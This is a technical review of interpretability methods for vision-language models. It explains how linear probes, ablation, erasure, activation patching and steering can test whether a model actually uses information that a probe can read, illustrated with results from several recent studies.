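In the card puzzles of Dai and colleagues, a model must choose a set of cards that respects several limits at once. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when shown one card at a time, but found a valid set in only 19.75 per cent of the eight-card problems. Guessing would succeed 1.8 per cent of the time, since only one of the 56 possible three-card sets is valid. The near-perfect results with two cards mean little, because the task is to choose both cards.

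The models can fail even when they read the whole grid correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all questions about single facts correctly for 362 of the eight-card grids, but found a valid set in only 5.8 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the right cards in 97.5 per cent of the problems when the prompt described them, compared with 12.25 per cent when it had to choose a valid set itself, so finding the cards isn't the main difficulty either. Much of the failure has nothing to do with vision, since giving Gemma-3-27B the facts as text raised its score to only 33.5 per cent.

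The pattern was similar when four models had to find the cheapest route through a network. They read every connection correctly, but with 16 connections they found the right route in only 13 to 43 per cent of the problems.

Dai and colleagues report that linear probes on the answer state can predict to some extent whether a card belongs to the solution. Cheap and light cards are more likely to fit within the limits, so a probe could beat chance by using each card's own cost and weight. A probe for individual cards may therefore do fairly well even if no hidden state represents a valid combination.

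Questions about facts that aren't visible in the picture also require two steps. To answer where an insect comes from, a model must first recognise the insect and then recall the fact. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe this two-step problem in *Too Late to Recall*. If the model forms its representation of the insect too late in the network, the layers that normally recall facts can't use it.

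In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sort such errors by asking the model further questions. A model counts as recognising a moth if it answers yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones, which would happen one time in 16 by guessing. If it recognises the moth but gives the wrong origin, the researchers ask again with the name in the question. A correct answer then means the model knew the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggests it didn't know the fact.

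Probes were trained to predict these outcomes before the model answered. The visual tokens were best for predicting recognition, and the states at the end of the prompt were better for predicting whether the answer would be right. The probes could barely distinguish facts the model didn't know from facts it couldn't recall. Choosing a remedy based on the predicted problem raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points, but some remedies give the model the name or the fact, so this gain doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were.

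### Things without a name

A model may also represent something well but have no word for it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models are much better at matching things across pictures when those things have names, even though probes find enough information for the task in both cases. Teaching models arbitrary names for new shapes removed most of the difference. This suggests that the models compare names rather than visual details, although learning the names also gave them practice with the shapes.

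The tilt of a surface is harder to put into words because it varies continuously. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict tilt almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992) from the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder onward, while models judged it poorly. The paper attributes the problem to the connection between vision and language. Models did reasonably well after training on the task, which is consistent with that explanation, but also with the probe having done better because it was trained on labels.

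The most direct way to test whether the last hidden state is poorly matched to the output words is to retrain only the output layer, because everything before it stays the same. When Alghisi and colleagues did this for counting, accuracy rose much more on synthetic pictures than on photographs. This suggests that a poor match between the last hidden state and the number words can explain some counting errors, but fewer of those in photographs.

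### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result in an experiment that researchers can run.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expectations override the evidence | Compare pictures that fit the expectation with pictures that contradict it, and strengthen the evidence inside the model | Errors follow the expectation, and the stronger signal corrects them |
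| The model doesn't combine the facts | Ask for each fact separately, then give all the facts as text | The single facts are right, but the combined answer is still wrong |
| The evidence doesn't match the output words | Retrain only the output layer | Answers improve on new kinds of pictures |
| The probe learned the task from its labels | Train the model on the same labels, or train a second probe on simple measurements of the picture | The gap closes, or the second probe does equally well |

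The first comparison isn't enough without the second part, because a model that barely detects a third leg would also tend to answer with the usual number of legs. For depth in Qwen3-VL-8B, both parts of the experiment support the first explanation. The evidence for the edited animals is still incomplete, because Zhou and colleagues located the effect of the edit but didn't test whether a stronger signal would correct the answer. An error can also have several causes. This may be true for the direction of arrows in diagrams, where training the language model reduced errors but left many.

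Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate how often models fail to use evidence they have. Their probe applies the logit lens to an object's visual tokens and checks across all layers whether the correct colour, material or shape ranks above the alternatives. The probe found both the object and the correct property in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

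To allow for mistakes by the probe, they also ran it on versions of the pictures with weaker evidence, for example with the object blurred. The share of errors with unused evidence is then at least

1 − P(nothing found in the original) / P(nothing found in the weakened version),

where both probabilities refer to questions the model got wrong. If the probe finds nothing in 20 per cent of the originals and 80 per cent of the weakened versions, the minimum is 75 per cent. The actual minimums were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 for Qwen. They hold only if the probe reports false evidence no more often when the evidence is truly missing than it reports evidence in the weakened pictures.

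The remaining errors may not be failures of perception, since a probe can miss information that is present. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes the same point about probes on averaged encoder features that did no better than probes with shuffled answers. A positive result also does not mean that the model had found the right object. Veikherman and colleagues' probe is given a box around the object, while the model has to find, for example, the traffic light before it can report its colour.

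Their last experiment suggests that this search is part of the problem. When they increased the model's attention to the object's region, the share of errors corrected was twice as high where the probe had found evidence as where it had found none. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) also improved accuracy in four model families, without any training, by highlighting the regions that received attention in deep layers. At least some of these errors therefore occur because the model doesn't make enough use of the right part of the picture, rather than because it lacks the evidence or the word.

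## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe reads?

Researchers train a probe on hidden states recorded from an already trained model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the model's own task plays no part in this step. The probe's accuracy depends on the hidden states and the concept labels, but not on what the model does with those states afterwards, so testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

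### Readable but unused

A probe can read a correlate, information that later layers ignore, or information that never helped the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the last possibility with small text models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Then they probed both for the tense of new sentences. In one type of model, the probe was right 82.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after past-tense training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

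Much of the tense information came from the models' initial word vectors, which already encoded it from training on other text. With random initial vectors, probe accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, and the remaining accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In another test, models had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. Probes could still detect a "c" inserted elsewhere at random, though less well in networks with fewer hidden units. The rule that sorted the real sentences by tense agreed with the probe's labels only 89 per cent of the time, so it probably missed a few present-tense sentences, but the artificial strings don't have this problem.

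The image encoder in a vision-language model plays the same role as those word vectors. It learned colour features in earlier training, and the running sum carries them through the language model. We should therefore expect a probe to find colour in the visual tokens at layer 20 even if no answer depends on the colour information at that layer.

### Unreadable but used

A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses, because a single hidden state may encode it nonlinearly or because it may be spread over several positions. For example, suppose an arrow connects nodes A and B, and the probe has to predict which node it points to. One patch encodes whether the arrowhead is at the left or the right end, and another encodes whether A is on the left or the right. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe on either patch is correct half the time. A linear probe on both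 patches together does no better, because the direction is the exclusive-or of the two facts. The model can still work out the direction by using attention to bring both facts to one position and a feed-forward network to combine them.

### Necessary and sufficient

Information at some place in the network is necessary if the model can't answer correctly without it. It is sufficient if inserting it into a run that lacks it produces the matching answer. Information can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse, when a model draws on two places, such as the patches along an edge and the question's tokens.

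| How the model combines the two places | Remove the information from one | Insert it into one when both lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The answer survives | The answer appears |
| It needs both | The answer is lost | Nothing happens |

Removing information can therefore fail to show that the model uses it, because a second copy takes its place. Inserting the information can also fail to show this if the model needs another half that is absent.

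### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model needs what the probe reads. Its main weakness is that the replacement may be a state that never occurs in normal use. If a hidden state contains +1 for red and −1 for blue, replacing that value with the average gives 0, which no picture produces, and nobody knows in advance how later layers will respond. Using the state from another randomly chosen picture avoids such values but also brings in that picture's content.

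Almost any damage can lower accuracy, so an ablation needs a control. The diagram study used one in which it replaced the same number of random patches. This control is lenient when much of the picture is blank, because blank patches may matter less for any question. A stricter control is to ask a different question about the same picture after the same ablation. If the model can no longer name the edge's colour but still counts the nodes, the damage is at least specific.

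An ablation that leaves the final answer unchanged is also ambiguous, because the model may normally use the ablated component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work on language models in which normally inactive components took over when another component was ablated.

### Erasing what the probe reads

Replacing a whole hidden state removes everything in it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to remove a single property. For a probe with one direction w of length 1, the erased state is

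h′ = h − (w·h)w.

In the toy example of cubes and balls, erasing colour turns the red ball (1, −1) into (0, −1) and leaves its shape intact. In a real network, a new probe can usually recover the property from other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, erased its directions, and repeated both steps until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

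They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right 94 per cent of the time because the word was visible in the input.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
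|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word starts a phrase (guessing gives 59), yet BERT predicted words just as well after that information was erased. Erasing it also made little difference when the word was hidden from BERT. BERT didn't need this information in its last layer, though it may have used it in earlier ones.

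Erasing the part of speech damaged word prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses information along the erased directions. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion for grammatical relations, but the evidence there is much weaker. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. In a second control, they gave the erased labels back as extra input and retrained the output step. Word prediction recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, which indicates that erasing the relations had also removed other information.

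Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was unrelated to the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to establish much. With the words visible, probes could read part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but erasing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. Probe accuracy can therefore be similar across layers even when the model differs greatly in how much it depends on a property at different layers.

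Later layers can also restore what an earlier erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers could rebuild the property from other information. This recovery is hard to reconcile with their remark that a model can't use a property if a probe predicts it no better than chance.

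Belinkov contrasts these results with an earlier study that adjusted a language model's hidden states to suit a probe that distinguishes singular from plural. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it used what the probe read.

### Patching a state or a direction

Patching tests sufficiency when it copies an intact state into a damaged run, and necessity when it copies a damaged state into an intact run. Because the copied state comes from a real input, it is usually less artificial than an averaged state. But patching transfers everything that differs between the two inputs, so the pictures should differ only in the concept being tested. As a control, a patch from a picture that differs in something else should leave the answer unchanged.

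To test the direction that a probe found, researchers can copy only the component along it. For a direction v of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work even if the model normally makes no use of the direction. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every picture, though a later layer would raise the score for "red" if it were positive. The model identifies colours by other means. Patching from a red picture, (1, 0), into a blue one, (−1, 0), along v = (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1), because their components along v differ by √2. The new state is (0, 1). The score for "red" rises because the difference in the first number, which the model ignores, caused the patch to increase the second, which is normally always 0.

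Copying the entire state would have given (1, 0) and changed nothing, so comparing the two patches is a simple check. Makelov and colleagues instead removed from v the part that the following weights map to zero and patched along the rest. If most of the effect disappeared, they called the original result an illusion. They found such directions inside the feed-forward networks of GPT-2, and argue that patches on the running sum are less prone to the problem.

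*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test also rejects good directions. Its example is a tiny network whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The natural direction is (0, 0, 1), and patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives only 1.8.

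This example depends on the direction's length, which the patching formula requires to be 1. When the direction is rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the result is 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the direction, but they expect this to make it look worse. The corrected example still doesn't show that the test is sound. With a single output, any direction with a readable part passes the rescaled test, including directions that work only by activating the dormant second number.

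Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is more convincing. The patches in the feed-forward layers changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured shifts in the scores, and most of these shifts were too small to change the answer.

Both sides expect such directions to be common but disagree about whether to call them illusions or simply facts about the network. Either way, a route that only the patch activates doesn't show what the model uses in ordinary runs.

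### Steering, and a case where removal works but addition doesn't

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change the output. This is a weak kind of sufficiency, because the model may never use the direction that way by itself. The test needs random directions of the same length as a control. It also needs several steering strengths, because adding too much of almost any direction ruins the output. As the work on emotions showed, the best layer for steering may differ from the best layer for probing.

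A model may use a direction even when steering along it has little effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, computed the difference between a model's average text state and its average visual state, and removed that direction while the model answered questions without images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points. Adding or amplifying it at the same layer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, possibly because the model already uses the signal as fully as it can.

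In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation questions from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. A probe that used only this direction separated navigation prompts from logic prompts perfectly at layer 5, which is consistent with the effect of removing it.

Probe accuracy and the effect of removal disagreed in BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images but one shared language model. The direction for the understanding pathway told the two kinds of prompt apart with 73 per cent accuracy, clearly better than random directions, but removing it did not hurt spatial questions more than the controls. Removing 16 directions lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial questions and 32.3 on the controls, which looks like general damage.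 Removing the direction for the generation pathway did have a selective effect, lowering scores on spatial questions by 16.8 points more than on the controls. The disagreement was reversed in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the direction whose removal did so much harm told the prompts apart with only 54 per cent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent.

These comparisons are limited evidence about space because a probe can separate navigation prompts from logic prompts by vocabulary. Navigation prompts contain words like "left" and "forward", and logic prompts contain "True" and "and". A probe given the whole hidden state separated the two perfectly at every layer of Chameleon.

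Chameleon's drop to 14 per cent is also odd, because the navigation questions ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and guessing would give 50 per cent. A model that had lost only information about the layout should score near 50. Chameleon must often have given no valid answer, or the opposite of the correct one. The removal clearly affected something the model needs for these questions, but that may have been the ability to answer in the right form.

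Zhang and colleagues also probed the navigation prompts alone for whether the endpoint is ahead of or behind the start. The probes were 83 to 90 per cent accurate, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. In Emu3, the probe was 90 per cent accurate, although the model answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the same questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, in most models, including Emu3, this probe was most accurate at the embedding layer, before the model could have followed the route, so it probably relied on simple cues in the text.

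### Influential patches outside the object

The patches where a probe reads an object need not be the ones that influence the output. This was the subject of a study of image encoders by S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*. They measured how well CLIP matched a picture to a description, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", then added noise to the picture and restored the original state of one visual token at one layer. The token's influence is

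Γ = (s_patched − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy),

where s is the match between picture and text. If noise lowers the match from 0.30 to 0.20 and the patch raises it to 0.27, Γ is 0.7. This tests how far a single state is sufficient to restore the result.

Over 100 samples, the correlation between a token's influence and its patch's overlap with the described object was only 0.062. In six larger models, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. The researchers conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the object.

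The overlap measure exaggerates this. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover together. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In the paper's main example, a token with an influence of 0.718 has an overlap of 0.049, so its patch could lie entirely inside the box. The share of each patch that lies within the box would be a better measure.

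Some influential tokens, however, did not overlap the object at all. This fits the finding that background patches in LLaVA-1.5 carry information about objects. S and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from the larger models is preliminary, and the result depends on how one damages the picture. In Qwen-2.5, the most influential token restored on average 54 per cent of the match with one kind of noise and 80 per cent with blur. Still, an experiment that ablates only the object's own patches may underestimate how much the model uses the object.

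### Swapping the points of a scatter plot

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found information spreading between patches in three models reading scatter plots. For pairs of plots, they took the encoder states of the patches containing data points in one plot and copied them into the model's run on the other. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the answer for the plot the states came from.

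At layer 0, every swap succeeded. This is mainly a check on the method, because swapping patches before the first attention step amounts to editing the picture. In deeper layers, swapping the points' patches worked less often, while swapping all the other patches worked about as well as before or better. Swapping the whole layer was always more effective than swapping either group alone. Once both groups contain information about the points, replacing only one leaves the model with evidence for two different plots. A lower success rate therefore doesn't mean the model has stopped using the points' patches.

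Linear probes on the encoder read the coordinates of the points with 100 per cent test accuracy in all three models. But when LLaVA-OneVision had to list the coordinates, its accuracy fell to 20 per cent on plots with many points, and probes on its language model did much worse than those on the encoder. Tartaglini and colleagues locate the problem where the encoder passes information to the language model.

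The swaps show that the encoder's states determine the answer, and the probes show that a linear readout of those states gives the coordinates. Neither experiment shows that the language model reads coordinates the way the probes do. Swapping only the component of the states along the probes' directions would test this. If the model uses those directions, the position it reports should move with the swapped component.

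### Is edge colour used at layer 18?

In the diagram study, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B usually names the colour of the edge between nodes A and B correctly. An ablation can therefore be informative, because it could measurably lower the model's accuracy.

The first step is to repeat the selection of readable patches at layer 18 with shuffled labels, a control the study lacks. If as many patches pass as with the real labels, the selection is no evidence that the patches encode the concept.

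Ablating the readable patches at layer 18 lowered the score by 30.7 points more than ablating random ones. The question's tokens had already attended to the intact patches in the layers up to 18, so the drop must come from losing information that later layers still need from these patches. That information may be the colour, or only what the model needs to find the right edge.

The study reports no further ablations, so the remaining steps are hypothetical. The first would be to erase only the probe's colour directions from the selected patches, compare the effect with that of erasing random directions, and check that the model can still identify whether the edge is solid or dashed. If it can, it is probably still locating the edge.

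The next step is to copy hidden states between two diagrams that are identical except that edge AB is red in one and blue in the other. Suppose that copying the states of the selected image patches at layer 18 from the blue run into the red run changes the answer to "blue" in 60 of 100 pairs, but in only 2 when the source diagram differs in the colour of another edge instead. The copied states would then be enough to change the reported colour in most pairs. In the other 40, the states of the question's tokens may already contain "red", and copying those as well would show whether this is why the answer did not change.

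Finally, one would copy only the component along the probe's directions. If 55 answers still change and the checks reveal no dormant route, the model probably reads colour in much the same form as the probe. If only 5 change, the model reads colour from these patches in some other form, and the probe has mostly found a correlate or a by-product.

None of the ablations would show whether the model uses the direction of the edge, because its answers are already near chance and could hardly get worse. Patching might still reveal a small effect if one measures the output scores instead of the answers, as it did for pictures of animals with an extra leg.

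The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results permits, for the model, task and kind of picture tested.

| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The probe beats its controls, and nobody has intervened | A probe can read the concept, or something correlated with it, at this place |
| A linear probe fails | This kind of probe can't read the concept at this place; the model may still have it and use it |
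| The model answers well, and erasing the probe's directions does no more harm than erasing random ones | The model doesn't need these directions here, though it may have a second copy |
| Erasure harms the task far more than random directions do, and other tasks survive | The task needs something along these directions, either the concept or a close correlate |
| Erasure harms all tasks alike | The intervention damages the model in general |
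| A patch between pictures that differ only in the concept changes the answer to match, and control patches don't | The patched states are sufficient to change the answer |
| A patch along one direction works, but a patch of the whole state doesn't | The direction can affect the answer, perhaps by a route that is normally dormant |
| Steering works, but erasure has no effect | The direction can influence the output; the model may not normally rely on it |
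| Erasure has a specific effect, but steering has none | The task needs the direction, and adding more of it doesn't help |
| The model answers at chance, and ablation changes nothing | No claim about use |
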